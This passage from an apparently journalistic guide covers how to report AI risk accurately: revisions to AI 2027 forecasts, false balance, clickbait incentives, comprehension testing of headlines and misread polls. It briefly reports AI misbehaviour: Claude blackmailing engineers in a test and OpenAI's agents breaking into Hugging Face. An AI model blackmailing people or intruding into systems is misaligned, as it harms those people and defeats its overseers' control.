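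The story became less accurate as it spread. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) has a headline about an expert who "changed his mind". The headline of Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* says that AI's destruction of humanity "is postponed". tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* has a headline about a man who warned of the end of the world by 2027, although the article puts that ending in mid-2030. All three articles mention that the new forecast has no date for the end of humanity, so it does not support the claim of a postponement.

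Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. The table compares medians for the same person and the same milestone. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Revision | Forecaster | Milestone | Old median | New median |
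|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained that the "delay" had begun to reverse within three months. Other forecasters also changed direction. Among those tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, all but one who revised their dates in 2025 made them later, and all who revised them between January and April 2026 made them earlier.

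A forecast's most likely year and its median can even move in opposite directions. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described its authors' forecasts as slightly shorter. But a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. The chance he gave of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%, so a headline about a one-year delay would have exaggerated a small change.

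### The November revision

The sharp change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This time the forecasters wrote an overconfident headline themselves. The rest of their title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out both "probably" and the condition.

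Their main evidence was a report by METR, which had studied Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. At the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising. Outsiders can't check everything behind the estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

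The Swedish news site Omni headlined an article *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* ("New AI report causes terror"), followed by the quotation "Can lose control over the future". In the article, the quotation is clearly Lifland's reaction, not METR's conclusion, and he was "very worried" that such a loss of control could happen within three to twelve months.

A revision doesn't by itself mean the earlier forecast was wrong. Someone whose median is 2028 already thinks AGI is as likely to come after 2028 as before it, so moving the median to 2030 after a year of slow progress is an ordinary response to evidence. But when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may well be faulty, and Lifland and colleagues look for reasons why theirs went wrong. A reporter can write that the evidence surprised the forecasters without writing that they had been certain of a different outcome.

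When AI progress is described as ahead of or behind a forecast, reporters should also check which measure is being used. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In November, the same group put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. The headlines "AI falls behind doomsday forecast" and "AI races ahead of doomsday forecast" could therefore both have appeared in 2026, citing the same group.

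An accurate headline for the January revision would have been "AI 2027 author now gives even odds of AGI by end of 2030, not 2028". One for November could have been "AI 2027 authors now expect AI to replace top AI researchers in 2027 unless companies slow down". Each article should explain which evidence changed the forecast.

### False balance and false consensus

False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or most experts favour one of them. False consensus means presenting a disputed view as if experts agreed on it. Reporters covering AI risk can make either mistake, sometimes by trying to avoid the other.

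Field cites one AI researcher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and another who thinks it is effectively zero. Interviewing both for balance could lead viewers to conclude that half of experts expect doom, but only one in ten participants in the AI Impacts survey gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more. Writing "scientists warn that AI could wipe us out" based on an open letter would create a false consensus, since a list of signatures doesn't show how many people refused to sign.

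Averaging can also create a false consensus. In the adversarial collaboration, the average of the concerned participants' 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 10%, but "experts put the risk at 10%" would describe neither group's view.

How much balance a story needs depends on whether the question has a known answer. Someone who denies that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face doesn't deserve equal space, because the company's records show they did. Nobody has comparable evidence about the probability of extinction. Counting experts on that question shows how common a view is, but the majority could be wrong.

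A report of a disagreement therefore needs three kinds of information:

1. How common each view is. Use a survey and describe who answered it, or admit that nobody knows.
2. What evidence each side relies on. Two experts may have read the same report and disagree about what follows from it.
3. What would change their minds. Ask each expert to name something that could happen within a year or two.

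The last question can be hard to answer. In the adversarial collaboration, participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Someone who can't name an event that would change their view may still be right, but readers should know that news in the next few years is unlikely to settle the argument.

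The dispute over the November forecast is easier to report this way because it concerns the near future. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts METR's evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress will be much slower than such forecasts predict. Naam relies on data from OpenAI and Google, where AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on data from Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

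Three views from blogs can't show what most experts think. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about AGI's arrival in spring 2026, before METR's report, so its answers can't show how experts reacted to it. With that gap acknowledged, a reporter could write:

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, and no survey has yet shown which view is more common. The AI Futures Project thinks AI probably will unless companies slow down, because progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled in speed. Naam thinks 2027 is much too soon, because AI at OpenAI and Google still struggles with long tasks in everyday work. His case will weaken if these systems start to complete those tasks over the next few months, and the case for 2027 will weaken if progress at Anthropic falls back to its old speed.

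## Choosing what a newsletter or feed is rewarded for

A fair paragraph about a disagreement between forecasters takes longer to write than "AI will replace researchers in 2027", and it may attract fewer readers. Whether writers keep writing such paragraphs depends partly on which metrics determine their pay or the size of their audience, and those metrics differ between channels.

| Channel | What counts as success | Who sees the figure | What it favours |
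|---|---|---|---|
| News paid for by advertising | Clicks and page views | Editors, advertisers and often reporters | Many stories, each with a headline that gets clicks |
| Subscription newsletter | Opens, clicks, new paying readers, cancellations | The writer, sometimes a sponsor | Subjects and opinions that readers will pay for |
| Ranked social feed | Likes, replies, shares, time spent on a post | The platform; the public sees likes and shares | Posts that people react to on the spot |
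| Video or podcast | Watch or listening time | The creator; the public usually sees only views | A gripping start and longer episodes |

A site that charges advertisers per visit earns as much from a reader who leaves annoyed after three seconds as from one who learns something. Mukherjee, Dutta and Mani (2019), in *The Antecedents and Rebroadcast Consequences of Clickbait*, found that outlets that publish only online used more clickbait than those that also print or broadcast. Outlets with more former journalists among their top managers used less. (The paper's abstract has this last result the wrong way round.)

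Paid subscriptions give a newsletter's writers more reason to be accurate, because readers who feel cheated can cancel. But readers must first notice the errors, and many people pay for a newsletter because they already agree with it.

On a ranked feed, software guesses what each user will react to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) explains that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. Feeds can also discourage links. *Analysis confirms links reduce engagement for news publishers on X/Twitter* (Owen, 2026) reports that among thousands of posts by 18 publishers, those with links got much less engagement. Writers who respond by leaving out the link to a safety report make their claims harder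 to check.

Longer videos earn more per view. One YouTube creator earned about $7 per 1,000 views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, because the longer video had more advertisements.

### Why open rates mislead

Newsletter services count an email as opened when a device downloads a tiny invisible image placed in the message. Since September 2021, Apple's Mail app has offered a privacy setting that downloads these images in the background, so an email can be counted as opened even if the person never reads it. Email programs that block images cause the opposite error, because real opens aren't counted.

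Suppose 1,000 people get a newsletter and half of them use Apple's setting. If 30% of all readers really open it, the service counts all 500 Apple users and 150 of the others, and reports an open rate of 65%. If a better subject line raises the true rate to 36%, the service reports 68%. A 20% increase in opens then looks like an increase of less than 5%, and the writer may mistake it for chance.

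Clicks on links inside the email are a better measure, though some companies' security software follows every link to check it, which adds false clicks. Clicks are also rare. If 4% of readers click, a test needs about 39,000 people per subject line to reliably detect a 10% relative difference. Most newsletters are far too small for that, so a writer who picks winning subject lines from weekly tests is mostly picking by chance.

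Research on newsletters is thin for similar reasons. The large public trials of headlines come from websites. The study of the Dutch company Blendle used newsletters but measured clicks on the headlines inside them, not how subject lines affected who opened the email. Advice on subject lines for AI news therefore rests mostly on evidence from other channels. Even a perfectly measured open rate wouldn't show what people who didn't open the email took from its subject line.

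### What writers do when someone pays them for clicks

Good experimental evidence shows that rewards change what people write. For *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 freelance writers to summarise research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. Every writer worked from an abstract, a press release and a link to the paper, and each summary had a headline and about three sentences. Some writers could earn an extra $5 if a reader then answered questions about the research correctly. Others could earn it if a reader clicked to learn more, or if a reader thought the summary would be widely shared.

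| Result | Paid to inform | Paid for clicks | Paid for shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pieces of information per summary | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Summaries that mention who or what the researchers studied | 48% | 39% | 34% |
| Readers who clicked for more | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Questions answered correctly from the summary alone | 57% | 5.5 points lower | 6.8 points lower |

The writers who wanted clicks or shares replaced details with lines that weren't in the source, such as promises that readers would learn how to sleep better. They did not make more false statements about the research. An editor who checks only for false statements would have passed nearly all of this work.

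Readers who clicked got the full material and answered about 82% of questions correctly, so the extra clicks made up for part of the loss, but only part. With summaries written to inform, readers got 62% right overall, counting those who clicked. For the clickbait summaries to leave people equally well informed, about 34% of readers would have had to click, rather than 25%. This is harder to achieve on social media. If 6% click on an accurate post, as Bailey and colleagues found for links on Facebook, about 23% would have to click on a clickbait version, assuming that readers learn as much as they did in the experiment.

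The damage was smaller when readers had to answer from memory, because they forgot much of what they had read in the better summaries. The freelancers also had no reputation to protect, unlike a reporter with a byline. But many people who write AI newsletters or run anonymous accounts work under much the same conditions.

### What Facebook's action against clickbait changed

Facebook tried to change what its feed rewarded. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, reported a survey in which, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. But headlines that withheld information to make people curious got many clicks, so the feed showed them to more people. Facebook therefore began ranking posts partly by how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking, and by whether those who clicked also liked or discussed the post.

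Upworthy's monthly visitors fell from 80 million in late 2013 to 20 million a year later. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019) attributes the fall to Facebook using reading time to rank posts, and dates that change to November 2013. Facebook didn't announce the change until August 2014, so it may explain only the later part of the fall.

In 2014, Nieman Lab pointed out that sites with viral headlines might escape the new rule if visitors stayed for a few minutes. Two years later, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) acknowledged that publishers were still relying on clickbait. Facebook's staff had sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld essential information or exaggerated, and had built software to recognise phrases typical of clickbait. Publishers that persistently used such phrases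 would appear lower in the feed. In 2017, Facebook began to treat withholding and exaggeration as separate signals (Poynter, 2017). Such software, like a reader trained to spot the same phrases, can't catch a headline that misleads in ordinary words.

Publishers seem to have moved on to other techniques. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* cites reports by Buzzsumo, a company that tracks what people share. The top curiosity-gap headlines got millions of Facebook shares before the 2017 change, but only two passed 200,000 afterwards. Partisan sharing grew, and the headlines with the most engagement promised an emotional effect, with phrases such as "will make you". *Click me…!* describes Facebook's 2018 announcement that it would favour posts likely to produce comments, shares and reactions, which gave publishers another reason to provoke people. The evidence that one style replaced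 the other comes from industry counts, and American politics was changing at the same time, so Facebook's rules can't fully explain the shift. But if an editor bans one technique and keeps rewarding clicks, writers will probably find another.

### What a ranked feed selects

Milli and colleagues tested what engagement ranking adds to people's own choices of whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and compared the top ten tweets the ranking software had picked for each person with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

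The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the others, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than 68% of the others. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

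Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than those in the chronological list overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's trials had shown that ranking made people spend longer on the site. Time spent is therefore a poor guide to what people think is worth reading, at least in politics. The same will probably be true of posts about AI risk that blame a party or a group.

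One possible remedy is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets that each user said they wanted to see. It had less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The list worked better when the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

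A newsletter resembles that third list because every subscriber has asked for it. Someone who subscribes to three newsletters by people alarmed about AI, or three by people who find the alarm absurd, may have a calm inbox but never read the other side's best argument.

The study covered one platform at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months found no significant effect on how much they disliked the other party. The ranking may affect what people write for the feed more than what they believe after reading it, but neither kind of study measured that.

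### Does clickbait cost trust?

*Did clickbait crack the code on virality?* (Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn, 2022) tested whether readers punish misleading headlines, using a controlled experiment and a field study. In the experiment, emotion and curiosity encouraged sharing, but some readers recognised the tactic. They judged the publisher less trustworthy, less competent and less sincere, and were less willing to share the article.

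The field study used 19,386 articles from 27 publishers, and people had rated each article as clickbait or not. In the 2019 working paper, clickbait articles got about 69 fewer retweets than other articles, and the average article got 145. The researchers matched similar articles and accounted for each publisher's follower count, but they could not randomly assign headlines. Part of the gap may therefore exist because clickbait headlines often appear on trivial stories that few people would share under any headline.

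Other studies of sharing suggest the opposite. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter (X)* (2024) covered 25,600 tweets from four American outlets, and those with more sensational features got more likes and retweets. The findings may conflict because studies group different techniques under one name. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* separates posts that provoke anger from those that withhold information. Posts that provoked anger were nearly three times as likely to be shared as posts without clickbait, while those that withheld information were shared less. If AI news works the same way, "See what this chatbot told a child" will get clicks but few shares, and "Tech bosses knew their chatbot was hurting children" will be shared widely.

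The loss of trust from clickbait is uncertain too. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* tested the same article on American jobs figures under a plain headline or one such as "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" It found no effect on trust in the media, either among paid survey-takers or among people who had clicked on an eye-catching Facebook advertisement. Each person saw one headline on one occasion, so the study can't rule out a slow loss of trust over years. But an editor who avoids clickbait only because it is bad for business may abandon that policy after a single week in which clickbait does well.

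### Newsletters about AI

A daily AI digest has to fill the same space whether or not anything important has happened. Marisa Porto describes the result in Straight Arrow: "The system rewards what's new to the marketplace." The journalist Charlie Warzel says reporters tend to converge on a subject because their own social media feeds make it seem that everyone is discussing it. A digest compiled from those feeds can present one busy conversation as several developments.

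A digest seldom has room to follow up on old stories. A reader who learned in 2025 that Claude blackmailed engineers in a test, but never saw that later models stopped doing so, has an outdated belief even though the original item was correct. On a quiet day, an editor could use the empty slot to revisit a claim from six months earlier.

Sponsorship gives a newsletter a reason to please its sponsors as well as its readers. An AI company that pays for space can see how many readers click on its advertisement and can decide not to book again. It doesn't have to ask for favourable coverage, because the writer can guess which stories would annoy regular sponsors. This pressure can favour either alarm or reassurance, depending on what the sponsor sells. A firm that sells protection against AI-driven hacking benefits when readers are worried, while one that sells AI assistants to hospitals benefits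 when they are calm. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much sponsorship changes AI newsletters. Disclosing the sponsorship within any item about the sponsor, and not only at the foot of the email, at least lets readers allow for possible bias.

People who want the public to take AI risk more seriously also publish newsletters and videos. Many depend more on donors than on advertisers, so they most need a figure they can show funders. Mox, which planned a paid three-month fellowship for 20 makers of AI safety videos, put the going rate at about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar and called this an opportunity for "attention arbitrage".

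### Putting a price on a minute of attention

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to improve on raw viewing time. They score a channel in quality-adjusted viewer minutes:

views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The audience score is 1 for a random person and higher for viewers with more influence. Fidelity covers how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. The message score runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the scorer wants people to hear.

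Suppose a ten-minute video gets 100,000 views and viewers watch a third of it on average, for a total of about 333,000 minutes. Multiplying that by scores of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for message gives 500,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $10,000, each dollar bought 50 of those minutes. Someone who scored the same audience at 12 instead of 4 would get 150 per dollar.

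Abramovitch and Austin estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar. But the estimates are sensitive to the data used. A creator on their list objected that they had undercounted viewing time on his short videos about tenfold and overstated his costs. He recalculated his score as 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch rejected the change in costs because the original figure included unpaid work.

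A larger problem is that the formula has no term for accuracy. A video that convincingly teaches viewers something false could score well on fidelity and, if the falsehood suits the scorer, on message too. The formula also gives a creator who wants a grant no reward for adding a qualifier such as "in a constructed test". A funder could fix this by having someone who disagrees with the video check its claims, then multiplying the score by the share found to be accurate.

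Advocates still have a reasonable case for seeking attention. Most people will never read a safety report, and a careful video with 200 viewers informs few of them. AI companies spend heavily on publicity, so critics who refuse to compete for attention leave the subject to them. In Serra-Garcia's experiment, the extra people who clicked did learn more. If the risk is as high as many of these advocates believe, they have good reason to avoid dull titles.

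One problem with an exaggerated title is that people who don't click, usually the majority, see the exaggeration without the explanation. Exaggeration also makes it easy for critics to refute the title and ignore the argument. And an advocate who tracks clicks may exaggerate more over time without noticing, because each slightly stronger title gets more clicks than the last.

Both arguments allow for an eye-catching title that is true. "I quit my job over a 10% risk" can attract as many people as "AI will kill us all", and someone who reads no further learns one person's estimate. When the accurate title attracts fewer people, an advocate who chooses the stronger one accepts that some readers will believe something false so that others will pay attention. An advocate who would be embarrassed to explain that choice to the misled readers probably shouldn't make it.

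### When software rewrites the headline

Even a careful title may not reach readers as written, because phones, search engines and email programs now summarise stories and sometimes replace their headlines. In December 2024, Apple showed users a notification summary under BBC News's name which falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had published no such story. Apple suspended summaries for news apps the following month.

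Error rates depend heavily on the task. Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5, now long out of date, write 360 summaries of the same research. When told to inform, it averaged 0.15 inaccurate statements out of 5.4 per summary, compared with about 0.35 inaccurate statements for the freelancers. Fewer than 3% of the model's statements were inaccurate, though up to 15% of its summaries could have contained an error. It also added much less material of its own than the freelancers did. But when told to attract clicks or shares, it left out details of the research, as they had.

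The European Broadcasting Union found a significant problem in almost half of AI assistants' answers. That looks far worse, but those assistants had to find and choose their own sources, and the judges counted faulty sourcing as well as wrong facts. A newsletter writer who pastes in a full safety report and asks for a summary is closer to Serra-Garcia's set-up, while one who asks a chatbot "What happened in AI safety today?" is closer to the broadcasters' test.

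The instruction given to a model matters as much as which model is used. Telling it to "write a subject line that gets opens" recreates the incentive that led the freelancers to drop details. If it is told instead to "state the main finding and its most important condition in 12 words", the writer can check the result against the source.

### What an editor can change

The open rate is the easiest metric to drop, at least for choosing between subject lines. Raw counts of shares and replies should go too, because a story that made people furious can get as many as one they valued.

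Two measures are easy to add. First, a newsletter can ask at the end of each item whether it was worth the reader's time, which is close to what Milli and colleagues asked about tweets. Since readers may reward items they agree with, the editor should also record how many items gave the strongest opposing evidence. Second, the newsletter can count how many new subscribers cancel within three months, grouped by the headline that brought them in. If a headline attracts 300 subscribers and 200 of them leave, it was less successful than it first looked. Neither measure shows what readers understood, which has to be tested separately.

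Some numbers that help run the business are harmful to the writer. An editor needs to know which stories bring in paying readers, and a publisher needs to know whether a sponsor is happy, but a reporter halfway through a story about that sponsor needs neither. The writers in Serra-Garcia's experiment changed their work for a chance at $5. The experiment doesn't show whether hiding the figures would have prevented this, since even a writer who never sees a click count can guess what gets clicks. But it suggests that bonuses tied to clicks are a bad idea and that a bonus based on what readers get right is a practical alternative.

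Someone who runs a newsletter alone is its writer, editor and publisher, so they can't hide the audience figures from themselves. They can still choose to check the figures once a month, after the issues have gone out, and to write each subject line before opening the dashboard.

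## Testing what readers understood and correcting errors

An editor who shows a headline to one colleague before publication can catch some misreadings, but can't tell how many readers would share them. To find out, the editor can run a comprehension test, in which randomly chosen readers see different versions of a story and then answer the same questions about it. This works like an A/B test, except that the editor counts correct answers instead of clicks.

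### Two versions and four questions

Suppose five analysts at the invented Marlow Institute estimate an 8% chance that an AI-run cyberattack stops card payments in Britain for more than a day by the end of 2030. An editor is choosing between two headlines, "AI attack could cripple card payments, experts warn" and "Five analysts see 8% chance of AI attack halting UK card payments by 2030". To test them, the editor shows each participant one headline, with the picture and summary line that would appear beside it, and asks four questions.

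| Question | What the source supports | A mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened? | An institute published a forecast | An attack has taken place |
| How likely is the harm? | 8% | More likely than not |
| By when? | The end of 2030 | Within months |
| Who says so? | Five analysts at one institute | The government, or experts in general |

Participants should type their answers before they see any options, because the options give clues. The editor should decide in advance which answers count as correct (for the probability, perhaps anything from 5% to 12%) and record "I don't know" separately from wrong answers.

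The more specific headline contains most of the answers, so people could score well just by remembering its words. An extra question about whether the analysts think the attack is more likely than not to happen by 2030 would require people to use the number. The editor can also ask how worried people are, but that question has no correct answer and shouldn't count towards the score.

People in a headline test have to agree to take part before they see a headline. An editor who emails two subject lines and then questions whoever opens each email is comparing two different groups. A subject line with the word "cripple" might attract readers who were already worried about cyberattacks, and their answers would partly reflect what they believed beforehand.

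### How many readers a test needs

The number depends mostly on how small a difference the editor wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers for the two versions, a standard formula is

readers per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power. At these settings, two equally clear headlines will appear to differ in only one test in 20, and a real difference of the assumed size will show up in four tests out of five. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 385, so about 390 readers per version is a sensible target.

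| Change to detect | Needed per version |
|---|---|
| Correct answers rise from 50% to 70% | About 90 readers |
| Correct answers rise from 50% to 60% | About 390 readers |
| Correct answers rise from 50% to 55% | About 1,560 readers |
| Click-through rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1% | About 163,000 impressions |

Click tests need many impressions (showings of a headline to one person) because the difference between click rates of 1.0% and 1.1% is only a tenth of a percentage point. An editor with a few hundred willing readers can therefore run a useful comprehension test but not a useful click test.

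A test with only 100 readers per version can detect a gap of about 19 percentage points in correct answers, and bad headlines can cause gaps that large. In the second clickbait experiment by Carcioppolo and colleagues, people who saw only an accurate headline averaged about 0.6 more correct answers on three questions than people who saw only an exaggerated one, or 20 percentage points per question.

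The result is still an estimate. If 195 of 390 readers answer correctly after one headline and 234 of 390 after the other, the measured gap is 10 points, but the true gap could easily be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. An editor who compares the headlines on all four questions has up to a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding at least one difference where none exists, if the answers are independent. Choosing the most important question beforehand avoids this added risk.

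### What the polls of September 2026 asked

Most opinion polls about AI ask about attitudes, which have no correct answer, so they don't test whether people understood what the press published. Their results also depend heavily on the question asked.

At least five American polls on the dangers of AI appeared in September 2026, soon after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a poll by Reuters and Ipsos. The other three are in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

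| Poll | Dates | Subject of the question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worry about it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
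| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

News reports of the Politico poll gave a figure of 63%, which includes everyone who called the risk moderate and falls to 37% without them. Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73% includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and falls to 38% without them. In each poll both figures are correct, but the higher one suggests a large majority and the lower one a minority.

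The polls also measured different things. Politico's participants judged how large the risk was, while Quinnipiac's reported how concerned they were. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might call that a small risk and still be very concerned, because of what is at stake.

The Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos results don't confirm each other, even though both were 73%. "Serious harm to society" could mean job losses or fraud, with no threat to anyone's survival. The Straits Times' headline makes readers more likely to confuse such harm with a threat to survival, because it replaces "serious harm" with "disaster".

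Comparing two polls from the same pollster can be just as misleading. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. The headline "Concern about AI falls from 80% to 73%" would be false, because the March question was about AI in general and the September one was about human survival. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed.

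CBS News reports that views of AI don't closely follow partisanship. A few days later, YouGov, which also conducted the CBS poll, found a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. The questions differed, so both findings may be right, but a reporter who had seen only one poll could confidently write "AI fears unite America" or "AI fears divide America," depending on which poll it was.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. When Politico asked participants to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Small changes in wording don't always change the results this much. In April 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause, with and without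 arguments for and against, and support stayed between 57% and 61%.

Questions about likelihood and importance produce much lower figures than questions about concern. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 45% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A few weeks later, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026). When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 9% to 16% included AI or robots.

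People readily tell pollsters they are "somewhat concerned". In the April 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. More people were concerned about extinction from AI (46%) than about extinction from any cause (43%), which makes little sense unless naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

### How 63% became a terrified majority

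Politico's result changed as other outlets repeated it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary.

| Outlet | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day" | "Moderate risk" has gone |
| Common Dreams | "63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity" | A judgment has become an emotion |
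| Futurism | "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI" | The emotion is stronger, its object is AI in general, and "now" suggests a rise |

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), a Futurism article, roughly reports the 63% result and includes the word "moderate". But nothing it reports from the poll measures terror, and a single poll can't show an increase.

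YouGov's spring survey came closer to measuring fear. Respondents could pick any number of feelings about advances in AI, and 23% picked "scared" while 54% picked "cautious". Fear may have grown by September, but the 23% share would have had to more than double for a majority to be even "scared".

News outlets also disagree about what the 17% were almost certain of. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that they think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, whereas Landymore writes that they are almost certain it could. The difference is large, because someone can be certain that an asteroid could destroy humanity and still think this very unlikely to happen. The Blaze also uses a curiosity-gap headline, saying that most people "think AI could do this to humanity" without naming "this".

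Jain's title makes the opposite mistake. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI among their top two issues, but that doesn't mean they "don't care". A voter can take the danger seriously and still put the rent and a parent's medical bills first.

An accurate headline for the Politico poll would have been "Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity", and the Express Tribune's headline came close.

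### Did coverage change people's minds?

Repeating a poll question might show whether opinion has moved. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two results for 2025. The last column lists some news from the months before each poll.

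| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Earlier AI news |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | Open letter calls for a six-month pause |
| November 2023 | 43% | International AI safety summit |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | California's governor vetoes a bill on catastrophic risks |
| March 2025 | 37% | DeepSeek releases a powerful Chinese model |
| June 2025 | 43% | "AI 2027"; Claude's blackmail test |
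| March–April 2026 | 45% | Hostile posts on Moltbook |

Such a table doesn't show why concern rose by six points between March and June 2025. The blackmail story appeared in between and may have frightened people, but hundreds of other stories also appeared, and millions of people were trying the systems for themselves. The rise is also only just larger than the margin of error. If each poll has a margin of about 4 points, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

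The rest of the series has no simple explanation. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, although AI was improving quickly and was constantly in the news. By spring 2026 it had returned to roughly its starting level.

YouGov also changed the population it surveyed, from all adults in the two 2023 polls in the table to only citizens in those of June 2025 and spring 2026. The first poll asked about the proposed pause before it asked about extinction, and YouGov suspected that this order might have made people more worried. Within days it ran a second poll that changed the order and several other things. That poll again found 46% concerned, so the order probably made little difference.

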